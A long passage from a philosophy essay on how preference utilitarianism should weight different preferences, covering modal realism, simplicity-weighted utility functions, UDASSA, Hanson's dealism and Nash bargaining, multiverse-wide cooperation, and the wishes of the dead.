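If u has a weight of 0.51 and −u has 0.49, the pair contributes only 0.02 × u(x). A weight's size matters less than how far it exceeds the weight of the opposite preference. Any weighting rule that avoids the tie must therefore favour some preferences over their exact opposites, and its defenders need to justify this. They could argue that some utility functions are simpler or fit actual creatures better, or that some people have more to offer in a deal.

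### If every possible world is real

The philosopher David Lewis had to answer a related worry about his modal realism, the view that every world that could exist does exist and is as real as ours, though nothing in one world can affect another. On this view, somebody just like Eli does exist, in a world where a woman just like Mara met the right man.

It also seems to follow that what we do makes no difference to the total amount of good. Whether I save a drowning child or let the child drown, a counterpart of mine in another world does the opposite with a similar child. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) notes that Lewis credited this argument to the philosopher Robert Adams.

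Lewis accepted that the total across all worlds never changes, but thought this was a problem only for especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the good wherever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. He had little sympathy for them. In *Reply to McMichael* (1978), he had called it a "strange doctrine" that only the total matters, so that one Martian's kindness to another could cancel out the harm I do to you.

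Lewis thought morality is about our own world. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes his remark that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough". Lewis called our moral aims egocentric, but Nolan explains that he didn't mean they were selfish. Caring about one's family, one's country or everyone on one's planet would all count as egocentric in his sense.

This reply is harder for a utilitarian to give, because someone who refuses to give people less weight for living far away or in another century needs a reason to ignore those who live in another possible world.

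Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, offers a reply that doesn't require ignoring them. In Newcomb's problem, you can take one or both of two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Lewis thought you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes and taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Hill applies the same reasoning to the drowning children:

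| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You save a child | two saved | one saved, one dead |
| You let a child drown | one saved, one dead | two dead |

You can't affect what your counterpart does, and saving the child means one more survivor whichever column you are in. Anyone who agrees with Lewis about Newcomb's problem should therefore save the child.

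This argument's weakness is that modal realism seems to rule out two of the four results. If your counterpart always does the opposite of what you do, there can't be two people saved or two dead. A perfect predictor also rules out two of the four results in Newcomb's problem, but we can at least imagine the predictor making a mistake. The full collection of possible worlds couldn't have been different, so Hill has to appeal to impossible worlds to make sense of the comparison. He is also undecided about Newcomb's problem, and so about whether the argument succeeds.

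Cresswell answers Adams's argument differently, arguing that we can say whether a statement about what someone ought to do is true in a given world before settling what possible worlds are. If so, our obligations don't depend on whether the other worlds are real, and a philosopher who thinks of them as abstract objects is no better off than Lewis.

Hill's and Cresswell's replies wouldn't help someone who gives every possible utility function equal weight. The cancellation argument is about histories of a single world, and our choice does affect which of them comes about. The histories tie because of whose preferences we include in the sum. We could break the tie by applying Lewis's focus on our own world to preferences as well as lives, but we would then have to leave out Eli, whose preferences nobody in our world has.

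## Weighting utility functions by simplicity and by fit to physical things

Unequal weights need a justification, and Oesterheld looks for one in statistics. His version of preference utilitarianism includes every possible utility function but weights each one by how simple it is and how well it explains something that physically exists.

### Finding preferences in a physical world

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a list of people with known utility functions, but a physical description of the world doesn't include one. Brains obey the same laws as everything else, so a complete theory has to specify which objects have preferences and what they prefer.

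To keep the problem manageable, Oesterheld replaces our world with a cellular automaton, which is a set of cells, usually arranged in a grid. Each cell has one of a few possible states, and all the cells update together at every time step according to a fixed rule. In the Game of Life, the best-known example, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Patterns can move, collide and build other patterns, but none of them is labelled as an agent.

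A history gives the state of every cell at every time step. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time. A pattern that responds to its surroundings is a structure, but so is a random scatter of cells from opposite ends of the grid.

If we came across a very odd organism, we might find out what it wanted by putting it in different surroundings and seeing what it brought about. If every place became warmer, warmth might be one of its goals. Disorder would increase too, but we wouldn't call that a goal, because disorder increases with or without the organism. Oesterheld formalises this reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

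P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure at a particular time. Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose s for a purpose, and P(u | s) is the probability that the purpose was to maximise u. He doesn't assume that s itself has a true intention.

P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. It is higher for utility functions that take fewer symbols to describe in some programming language. P(s | u) is the likelihood, the chance that a roughly rational person with that goal would pick s from all the structures that could occupy the same cells. The likelihood is higher the better s serves u, but lower if many other structures serve u equally well. This keeps the probability that the organism wants disorder low. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1 for each structure.

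Suppose a structure works like a thermostat, and we consider only three hypotheses about it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | P(u \| s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| Warmth | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.83 |
| Warmth on even days | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Somebody with no preference might pick any arrangement of the cells, and would rarely pick this one. The other two goals, warmth and warmth on even days, explain the thermostat equally well, because a thermostat that always keeps the room warm also keeps it warm on even days. Warmth gets nine times the weight only because it is simpler to describe.

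The structure's welfare in a history h is the average of the utility functions' values, weighted by these probabilities:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) u(h), over every possible u

If we score each goal by the share of relevant days that are warm, and give "no preference" a constant utility of 0, the thermostat's welfare is 0.92 when every day is warm. It is about 0.50 when only even days are warm and 0.41 when only odd days are. The aggregate objective then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

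W(h) = Σ U(s), over every structure at every time step in h

Oesterheld relies on rubble and random scatters of cells having a high probability only for constant utility functions, rather than first deciding which structures are agents.

### Why opposite preferences no longer cancel

Equal weights produced a tie because each utility function cancelled its opposite. That doesn't happen under these weights. Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis, that the thermostat's purpose is to keep the room cold. Cold has the same prior as warmth, but somebody who wanted a cold room would pick this device with a probability of only 0.0001. Warmth then gets a thousand times the weight of cold, so the two don't cancel.

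The prior alone could also break the tie, but only arbitrarily. Under the usual formula, every extra binary digit in a description halves the weight. If the shortest program for cold is the program for warmth plus a minus sign that takes two digits, cold gets a quarter of the weight of warmth. An objective based only on the prior would then favour warm histories even if nobody in them cared about the temperature. It would favour cold histories instead if the descriptions were written in a language where cold was the basic term.

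*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't use simplicity to determine what somebody wants, even when we know exactly how they behave. The paper explains behaviour by combining a reward function, which represents what the person wants, with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A thermostat, for example, could be seeking warmth competently, or it could be seeking cold and always doing the reverse of what would help. The two explanations predict the same behaviour and are about equally complex. An explanation that merely lists what the thermostat does, without giving it any wants, may be simpler than either.

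Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need an assumption about rationality that no observation of behaviour can provide. Oesterheld assumes that whoever chose the structure was roughly rational. That seems safe for a thermostat but less safe for people, who make systematic mistakes. If someone always puts off saving for old age, the formula will treat this partly as evidence that they don't care about old age.

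It also isn't clear what "rational" should mean. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether someone who wants money should take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld acknowledges that specifying the likelihood seems to require settling that dispute.

### Language, units and infinite sums

Another programming language might have a short word for "warm on even days" and need a long phrase for "warm". Swapping those two priors in the table also swaps the final probabilities. The thermostat's welfare when only even days are warm then rises from 0.50 to 0.87, although the device and its behaviour are unchanged.

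Armstrong and Mindermann note that a thing's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that translates between them. But that amount can be as large as we like, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In scientific prediction, more data can eventually outweigh a strange choice of language, but here the structure itself is all the evidence we have about its goals.

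The simplicity prior reduces the list to a countable number of utility functions by giving zero weight to any that no program can compute. But no program can find the length of the shortest description of every function, so nobody can calculate the weights exactly. We therefore can't apply the objective directly, and it is hard to evaluate because we can't work out its recommendations and check whether they are acceptable.

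To compare histories whose totals are infinite, Oesterheld suggests subtracting one history's terms from the other's and then adding up the differences. If a thermostat lasts forever and has a welfare of 0.92 at every step of one history and 0.50 at every step of another, both totals are infinite, but the first history is ahead by 0.42 at each step. The result can still depend on the order of the terms.

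Oesterheld openly sets aside the problem of units, hoping that treating every structure by the same procedure is fair enough. But his list contains u, 2u and every other multiple of u, all of which fit a structure equally well. If multiplying a function by a billion adds 20 binary digits to its description, its weight falls by a factor of about a million, so its contribution to the sum still rises about a thousandfold. Larger multiples can have descriptions almost as short, so the welfare of a single thermostat may be infinite. Restricting utilities to a range from 0 to 1, which Oesterheld mentions as an option, prevents this, but we would still have to decide whether to include both u and half of u.

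The utility level we give the constant functions also affects rankings, although adding 3 to all the utility functions does not, because every region of the grid contains some structure in every history. If "no preference" has a utility of 0.6 instead of 0, a thermostat whose room is warm only on even days has a welfare of 0.55, and replacing it with rubble at 0.6 counts as an improvement. Oesterheld's claim that constant functions are irrelevant to decisions therefore holds only if we set them all to 0.

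### Which objects count, and how often

In the example, 92% of the thermostat's weight goes to real preferences. A person's share can't be much higher, because the probabilities for any one structure add up to 1. If we compare single structures at a single moment, ten thermostats would outweigh nine people. Different priors might put more of a thermostat's weight on indifference, but Oesterheld admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the objective.

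The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, would give a thermostat's preference some weight, but so little that thwarting ten million thermostats would probably be better than letting one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. He thinks an animal's extra complexity adds moral weight. Oesterheld's formula has no term that directly gives complex creatures more weight, and its prior gives less weight to complex goals.

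The blogger niplav (2023) objects that if we go only by behaviour, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium, such as a stone at the bottom of a valley, seems to have satisfied them. The likelihood partly answers this, since almost any other object would also have rolled to the bottom, so the stone's resting place is weak evidence of a goal. This answer is less convincing for objects that actively keep themselves in one condition, as many simple devices and chemical systems do.

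#### Overlapping structures

We can take a thermostat alone or with any selection of the ten cells of air next to it, which gives 1,024 structures. If the air has no bearing on any of the goals, adding it reduces every likelihood by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each structure then has the same preference for warmth, so the formula counts that preference 1,024 times. On an infinite grid, the formula counts it infinitely many times.

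Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, describes the same problem in our own world. A human body is one physical system, and the body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of its forehead is another. Half of one person's brain plus half of the brain of a stranger on the other side of the planet is a third. A universe of N atoms has 2ᴺ subsets of atoms.

We could count only connected systems, but this doesn't rule out the body and its patches of air. Counting only the smallest minds, or only the largest, would leave out some that seem to matter. Suppose everyone in China used telephones to carry out the operations of a single brain, and this produced a collective mind. The citizens would still be conscious, and the collective mind's experiences would differ from theirs, so Tomasik thinks we should count both.

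A more promising fix is to describe each kind of experience as a pattern of processing and count only the smallest system that carries it out. This excludes the air, but there may be astronomically many patterns to check. Tomasik isn't convinced by any of these options and still counts the most obvious individuals at each level.

#### Long-lived agents

Because the formula adds up welfare at every time step, a thermostat that lasts a thousand steps counts ten times as much as one that lasts a hundred. Tomasik accepts this for preferences in general, because it seems odd to treat a preference held for a billion years and a similar one held for a millisecond as equally important. But he notes that this may also mean helping elderly people matters more than helping young people, if the elderly have held their preferences for longer.

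### Possible preferences, actual structures

Oesterheld's list includes all of Eli's possible utility functions, but their weights come only from structures in the history we are evaluating, and Eli isn't one of them. His love of music gets some weight from people who like music and a little from other objects it happens to fit. It would get the same weight if nobody had ever imagined him. So summing over possible utility functions doesn't amount to counting merely possible people.

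The formula is a version of the outcome-population rule that counts physical structures at particular times instead of people, so it also rewards creating agents that are easy to satisfy. Installing another thermostat in a room that is always warm adds 0.92 at every time step, while raising a person's utility from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4. Wanting warmth in a warm room is a simple goal, so the prior doesn't give it the low weight it gives to contrived goals that a structure satisfies just by existing. On niplav's view, the being that most strongly prefers to exist might look nothing like a human and could be a tiny, intricate web of diamond.

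### Weighting experiences by description length

A related proposal weights observers, rather than utility functions, by simplicity. Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) combined two ideas into what is now called UDASSA. The universal distribution gives any pattern of information a weight of roughly 2^−L, where L is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, with those weights.

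Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the shortest program for a human moment usually has two parts. The first generates a universe with simple laws, and the second picks out the observer. If finding one observer takes 300 binary digits and finding another in the same universe takes 310, the first has about a thousand times the weight of the second.

Finney was trying to explain what we should expect to experience. To turn the proposal into a moral objective, we can multiply each moment's happiness by its weight and add up the results. The weights have a finite sum even if there are infinitely many observers, so the total is finite as long as no single moment can be infinitely good or bad. This also deals with the thermostat's surroundings. Specifying one of the 1,024 selections of air cells takes ten extra binary digits, which divides that selection's weight by 1,024, so all the selections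 together count about as much as one thermostat.

UDASSA could give Eli some influence. The universal distribution covers every universe that a program can generate, and in one of them Mara may have met his father. If we applied the weights to people's preferences about other worlds as well as to their happiness, Eli's wish for more music in Mara's world would count.

#### Objections to the weights

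Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) notes that simplicity weightings give up neutrality about place and time. Most philosophers deny that where or when someone lives affects how much they matter. Under UDASSA, one person can get a thousand times less weight than another who is equally happy, because the first is harder to locate.

A reader commenting on *On infinite ethics* defends the weighting with an example. You flip a coin until it lands tails, and you must choose between suffering if this takes more than 100 flips and suffering if it takes fewer than 100. The first option has infinitely many bad outcomes and the second has only 99, but the first is clearly better because its chance of suffering is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The reader argues that counting people equally is like counting those outcomes equally, since both depend on where we draw boundaries. Two differences weaken the comparison.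 The coin's probabilities give us a reason to weight the outcomes unequally, and only one of the outcomes will happen, whereas all the people exist.

Wei Dai, who came up with UDASSA, later abandoned it. *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* reposts Dai's argument from 2007. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 versions of you, and 91 of them exist in the case where the die landed on 0, so UDASSA seems to make 0 the likely result. But guessing "not 0" helps your family in nine cases out of ten. Dai concluded that the weight of the outcomes you care about is what matters, not the weight of your own experience. A commenter replied that the 91% could still be correct as a prediction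 of what you will see, since your family is supported only once however many copies of you there are. Even then, the best weight for predicting experiences in this case is not a good weight for making choices.

Wei Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, criticized the universal distribution itself. The distribution depends on which universal computer is used to measure the length of a program, and nobody knows what could justify choosing one of the infinitely many. It also gives no weight to anything a program can't generate, which includes much of mathematics, so an AI built on it could never come to believe in such things, whatever evidence it saw. Dai tried measuring the length of descriptions in set theory instead, but then had to choose among set theories. Dai finally suggested reading the weights as a measure of how much someone cares about each outcome, which would make them subjective.

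The forum post *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* takes a similar view. Its author finds mathematical simplicity an arbitrary basis for concern, since one could instead give more weight to, for example, happiness in the most dramatic worlds. The author therefore divides concern among several weightings and limits how much utility each can contribute. Even if a new calculation shows that one weighting covers a trillion times as many people as expected, that weighting can't overwhelm the others. Whoever is choosing must again decide how to divide the concern.

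## Weighting people by what they bring to a deal

Hanson's proposal prompted Wei Dai's question about weights but didn't specify them. Under Hanson's view, which he calls dealism, the weights come out of a negotiation. He treats policy discussion as a search for deals that get people more of what they want. In his *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, advisers help by locating the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. The parties still have to choose a point on that frontier. Unlike preference utilitarians, dealists don't claim that giving people what they want is morally good, only that people who want things will want this kind of advice.

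Hanson would include as many parties as possible. His list in *Efficient Isn't Moral* covers animals, robots, racists, slave-owners, people of the distant past and future, and future people who may never exist. Including racists doesn't mean they get their way, because other people's offence at what racists want counts too. A reader objected that the dead can't take part in deals.

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Hanson described a range of possible deals, from a dictator imposing a passing preference on everything to giving some weight to every creature that has ever existed or could exist. He warned that stopping anywhere short of including them all was a slippery slope, and feared that we might eventually leave out people with low IQs or without Western values too. Another commenter pointed out that dead and merely possible people have no say in what happens now. Hanson replied by asking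 why anyone except the AI's builders should count, other than because the builders care about them.

Hanson's challenge means that anyone who draws a line has to give a reason for it. But it doesn't show that every line is arbitrary, and bargaining itself leads to one.

### How a bargain implies weights

Suppose two parties can reach any pair of utilities on the frontier u₁² + u₂² = 100. The mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the point with the largest product of gains:

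(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would get if they failed to agree, known as the disagreement point. If both are 0, the product is largest at about (7.1, 7.1). A planner who maximised u₁ + u₂ would choose the same point, so the bargain weights the parties equally.

Now suppose the first party can secure 6 alone.

1. The parties maximise (u₁ − 6) × u₂ along the frontier. The solution satisfies u₁² − 3u₁ − 50 = 0, which gives about (8.7, 4.9).
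2. At that point, a little more utility for the first party costs the second about 8.7 / 4.9 = 1.8 times as much.
3. A planner maximising a weighted sum would stop there only if the first party's utility counted 1.8 times as much as the second's.

| What the first party can get alone | Bargain | First party's weight relative to the second's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.1, 7.1) | 1 |
| 6 | (8.7, 4.9) | 1.8 |
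| 9 | (9.7, 2.5) | 3.8 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | the second party has no weight |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) explains that we can find weights like these for any point on the frontier. A bargain also doesn't need a common scale. If we doubled all of the second party's utilities, that party's implied weight would halve and the deal would stay the same. We don't need to choose a zero either, because we measure each party's gains from the disagreement point.

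Another way to choose a point is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example, the first party could gain at most 4 and the second at most 10, so they would settle at about (8.3, 5.6), with a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.8. Treutlein prefers Nash's rule, partly because removing outcomes that the parties wouldn't have chosen never changes its result.

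Hanson remarked that the best deals look a lot like maximising a weighted average of utilities. Wei Dai replied that some don't. One kind of exception involves chance. If Mara and Tom both want the only ticket to a concert, tossing a coin for it is a natural deal. But a weighted sum of their utilities never ranks the toss above both giving the ticket to Mara and giving it to Tom. With equal weights, all three options rank the same, and with unequal weights, the toss ranks below giving the ticket to whoever has more weight.

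### Parties with little to offer

Wei Dai asked why a dealist would give any weight to animals, who can offer little in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that those with little to offer may get little. The commenter mattnewport thought this settled whose preferences to count. Chickens can offer him only their flesh and can't threaten him, so he ignores their preferences. He found this position reasonable but didn't think it sounded like utilitarianism.

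Hanson added that creatures also get weight because others who have things to offer care about them. In the bargain with weights of 1.8 and 1, suppose one party values a chicken's utility at a tenth of its own. The chicken gets a weight of 0.18 if that party is the stronger one, and 0.1 if it is the weaker one. So a creature that can't bargain gets weight only if a party to the bargain cares about it, and the same degree of care gives it more weight when that party is stronger.

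Mattnewport's main objection was that weights based on what people can offer and credibly threaten amount to might-is-right. Suppose neither party can get anything alone, but the first can make the second lose 6 if talks fail. The disagreement point is then (0, −6), and the bargain moves along the frontier from (7.1, 7.1) to about (8.2, 5.7). The first party's weight rises to 1.4 although it contributes nothing new. Excluding threats from the disagreement point would require a reason from outside the bargain.

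Another commenter, denisbider, asked what anyone could offer or threaten once a single powerful AI decided everything. He concluded that weights based on bargaining would no longer make sense, and that every past, present and potential creature should count equally. The table suggests instead that the others would get no weight, because one party could get everything alone. Wei Dai thought the bargaining would happen earlier, while the AI was being built. He said that if Hanson programmed the AI, others would get weight according to how much they had helped him build it, or how much the helpers cared about them. This still sounded like might-is-right to denisbider. Wei Dai replied that the ability to provide services counted as well as might, and another commenter said that someone can care a great deal about others and still have strategic reasons to favour those who help.

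The economist Bryan Caplan attacked Hanson's standard with more extreme cases in his opening statement for a 2009 debate, which appears in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*. If six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it, the Holocaust would produce a surplus of $5.4 trillion. In another case, a slave trader owns 10,000 penniless orphans, and a millionaire cannibal wants to buy and eat them. Caplan reports that Hanson defends himself by saying he is merely an adviser who helps people get what they want.

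The first case is a strong objection to adding up what people would pay. It is a weaker objection to deals, since the victims would never agree, but that protects them only if their refusal can stop the killing. The orphans have no such protection, because the trader and the cannibal can go ahead without them and the orphans can't outbid anyone. They would survive only if somebody with money cared about them. Hanson's defence doesn't help with the design of an AI, because the AI would carry out the advice.

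Caplan returned to the subject in *The Deal Delusion* (Econlib, 2012), arguing that people often ignore deals because persuasion, moralising, trickery or bullying gets them more. He also suspected that Hanson's view was moral after all, since it treats keeping agreements as right and fighting someone who offers a reasonable deal as wrong. In a follow-up on Econlib, Caplan wrote that Hanson granted much of the critique. The weights stay fixed only if the parties honour the original deal after their power has changed. If two parties settle at (7.1, 7.1) and the first later becomes able to secure 6 alone, it will want to renegotiate.

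*Dealism* (2017), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, accepts much of the might-is-right charge. It concedes that if slaves in 1800 had too little influence to bargain for their freedom, dealism offered no way to free them. It replies that other moral systems didn't free them then either, unless they gave people a convincing reason to be moral. That may be true, but it only addresses what would have worked. A utilitarian who gives slaves full weight can at least say that slavery was wrong while it lasted.

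### What a merely possible person can bring

Someone who doesn't exist has no money, labour or threats to bring to a deal. Adam Ozimek, whom Hanson quotes in *Efficient Isn't Moral*, feared that counting the preferences of the non-existent would make it society's first priority to create as many of them as possible, perhaps by mandating pregnancy. Dealism doesn't lead to this, because forced pregnancy is a loss for the women, and people who don't exist can't compensate them.

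Clara or Dan might one day look after Mara and Tom in old age, but neither can promise it before being born. Until then, their weight comes from how much the couple, and others with something to offer, care about having them. Nobody has any plans for Eli, so he gets no weight. Hanson puts merely possible people on the list, but under his account of where weight comes from, most of them get zero weight. Distant generations get little more. According to *Dealism*, we have only tiny incentives to include people who will be born millions of years from now, because we can barely cooperate with them.

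One way to help weak parties is to have everyone agree before they know how strong they will be. Scott Alexander's *The Invisible Nation* (2014) imagines a world in which people make and keep every deal that could benefit them all. In one example, eleven people know that a runaway trolley will later kill ten of them unless the driver diverts it towards the eleventh. None of them knows who the eleventh will be. Each has a 91% chance of surviving if the driver diverts the trolley and a 9% chance otherwise, so all eleven agree that the driver should divert it, which is also what a utilitarian would recommend.

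Alexander applies the method to people with nothing to offer. Bullies might have no reason to spare children who can give them nothing in return, but two-year-olds who don't know whether they will become bullies or victims would sign a pact against bullying. If the bullying is racial and the two-year-olds already know their race, we have to imagine them making the pact in the womb. Moving the agreement earlier removes differences in power, but it also replaces an actual bargain with an imaginary one.

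Weighting people by what they bring to a deal also gives force to threats from creatures that may not exist. Alexander imagines telling a fetus that lizardmen might rule the world. If they do, they will torture any human who didn't promise, before birth, to spend life trying to create lizardmen if none exist. A fetus that took this threat seriously might agree. Merely possible creatures would then have a claim on people's whole lives, which Alexander counts as a flaw in the theory.

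### Cooperating with agents we can never meet

Some decision theorists think that we can also make something like a deal with agents who have no contact with us. Their starting point is a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people each send in C or D without communicating. C gives each of the other players $2, while D gives the sender $5. D pays the sender more whatever the others do. But if all twenty think alike, each can expect the others to make the same choice, which pays each player $38 if it is C and $5 if it is D. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. People who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually reject the argument, since sending C doesn't cause anyone else to send it.

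Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), applies the argument to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want other things. Suppose you are one of n agents who all decide alike. Each can either add b to their own utility or add c to the utility of k others chosen at random. If everyone takes the first option, you gain b. If everyone takes the second, you expect to gain n × (k/n) × c = kc. When k is 1, you should therefore help a stranger whenever c is larger than b, which gives your own preferences no more weight than anyone else's.

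Giving your own preferences extra weight would waste opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose two agents can each take 10 for themselves or give the other 11. If both count the other's utility at half weight, both take the 10, although each would get 11 if both gave. Treutlein proves a general version for agents whose utilities are sums of what each agent contributes. If their frontiers are smooth and they maximise different weighted sums, some other combination of actions would be better for all of them.

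Oesterheld rejects range normalisation as a way to set the common weights but considers variance normalisation promising. Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can leave some agents worse off than without a compromise. In one example, two agents' utilities have equal variance, so maximising the normalised sum takes 1 unit from the first agent to give 3 to the second. Utilitarians would approve, but the first agent has no reason to take part. Oesterheld makes a similar point against range normalisation, under which a millionaire might have to spend half of a fortune on a beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back. He suggests giving everyone equal gains from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources they put in, which brings back the advantage of the rich.

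#### Helping those who can't repay

This kind of cooperation doesn't require the people we help to be able to help us. Gary Drescher made this point in *Good and Real* (2006), whose moral system *Dealism* describes as close to its own. Oesterheld illustrates it with a long line of people, each of whom can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person before them. But if you don't know your place in line and everyone reasons alike, giving suggests that the person before you gave as well, so you would get $5 instead of $2.

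Generations form a line of this kind, so the argument could give weight to future people even though they can offer nothing in return for it. The argument fails if everyone knows their position in the line. The first person has nobody to receive from and so keeps the $2, the second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. They can prevent this only by committing to give before they learn their positions.

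#### Who counts, and for how much

The argument excludes many creatures that utilitarians want to count. We gain only by helping agents whose decisions resemble ours, and we can help only those who care about what happens in our part of the universe. Chickens and infants get weight only through agents who care about them.

In Treutlein's model, an agent's weight also depends on how common others believe its kind to be. Suppose some agents care only about music and others only about wilderness. All have equal resources, and spending x on a goal produces √x units of it. Each agent believes a share q of all agents is of the other kind. The best symmetrical compromise is then as follows.

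| q | Weight each gives the other goal, relative to its own | Resources spent on the other goal | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1/9 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain shrinks much faster than q because rarer partners receive less and give less. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of resources. These results assume a finite number of agents, although a universe large enough for the argument to apply is probably infinite.

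A compromise among everyone may also be unstable, because a smaller group can sometimes do better by leaving out the rest. It is also hard to know what our choices reveal about distant agents in different circumstances. Even if they think exactly as we do, we cannot infer from this which unequal deal they would settle on. CLR's *Overview* lists work on asymmetric cases and on cooperation with AIs, but the centre no longer treats the subject as a research priority.

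If the universe is large enough, it may contain someone like Eli. He would get weight if he reasoned as Mara does and cared about music in her world. If no one like him exists anywhere, q is zero for his kind, and so is his weight.

Agents who commit early enough can still end up acting for the sake of outcomes that never happen. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will later choose whether to take one cake each from a distant machine or send 1.2 cakes to the other. The first values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If both flavours are equally likely, they do best by agreeing to give all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. Each then has an expected utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both take their own cake.

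The machine turns out to make vanilla. The first agent gets nothing by honouring the agreement and would have had 1 without it. Sending the cake made sense only as part of a plan that would have benefited the agent if the flavour had been strawberry. A similar commitment, made before anyone knew who would exist, could give some weight even to an Eli who exists nowhere. But Mara already knows that she never met his father, and she has no reason of her own to make such a commitment now.

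## Weighting the preferences of the dead

Like Eli, Mara's grandmother Ruth can't make a deal, but she did exist, and she had preferences. She wanted her orchard kept, and Mara must decide whether to keep it or sell the land. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks how a preference utilitarian should treat past wishes about later events, like Ruth's. We could treat them on a par with present preferences always, sometimes or never. Two preferences are on a par if only their strength determines which one we should satisfy.

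### Satisfying someone who will never know

Preference utilitarians usually hold that an event satisfies a preference if it is what the person wanted, whether or not the person finds out. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, someone wants rhinos to survive, and the last ones die today. This frustrates the person's preference even if they never hear about it. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2026) discusses a similar case from Thomas Nagel, in which a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. This seems bad for him even if it never affects his experience. If ignorance is no reason to disregard a living person's preferences, it is no reason to disregard Ruth's either.

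In an exchange that Hanson reports in *Efficient Isn't Moral*, Adam Ozimek objected that we care about satisfying living people's preferences because they, unlike the dead, can know that their preferences are satisfied. Hanson replied that people want many things they will never observe, such as for their children to prosper after they are gone and for their donations to Africa to help real Africans. He thought people would be wary of any way of finding deals that gave them only the appearance of what they wanted.

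This answers Ozimek's point about knowledge, but it doesn't show that people's wants still count after they die. One of Hanson's readers argued that doing what people want benefits them only if we do it while they are alive. On this view, if we find a deal between the living and the dead only after the death, it benefits only the living.

Heathwood traces this kind of doubt to Epicurus. Harm seems to require someone to be harmed, and Ruth no longer exists after her death. Many defenders of posthumous harm reply that the harm occurs during the person's lifetime. If Mara sells the orchard, she makes it true that Ruth spent years wanting something that was never going to happen. Critics call this backward causation, but Heathwood thinks it is no stranger than the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If Mia smokes again five years later, the earlier cigarette wasn't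 her last, even though smoking again didn't alter that cigarette.

A preference utilitarian doesn't need to decide whether or when Ruth was harmed, because Ruth ranked the history in which Mara keeps the orchard above the one in which she sells it. Some theories of well-being exclude such preferences. Mark Overvold, for example, counts only desires for events that require the person to exist at the time. But this restriction applies to what is good for Ruth, and we can still count what she wanted.

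Luper (2004) warns in *Posthumous harm* that if nothing after our deaths could harm us, it would be irrational to care how our projects and reputations fare, and others could feel free to ignore our wills. Both results seem avoidable. I can care what happens to my grandchildren without thinking that it will be good or bad for me. And honouring wills benefits living people, who can plan on the assumption that others will carry out theirs.

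### Wishes people gave up and wishes they died with

Counting every past preference at full strength causes problems even when the person who held it is still alive. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a man who is indifferent about whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours it. On this view, if her old preference had a strength of 5 and her new one has a strength of 2, he should keep the house, frustrating her current preference for the sake of one she no longer holds.

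A more extreme case is a choice between two worlds. In one, beings are having the experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist after their deaths do exist. If the wishes of the dead are strong enough in total, giving those wishes full weight requires us to choose the world where no one is alive.

We could avoid both results by giving past preferences no weight. One justification is that only the pleasure of seeing our preferences satisfied has value. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this justification because it implies that a father's wish for his daughters to be happy, whether or not he ever learns that they are, also has no value of its own.

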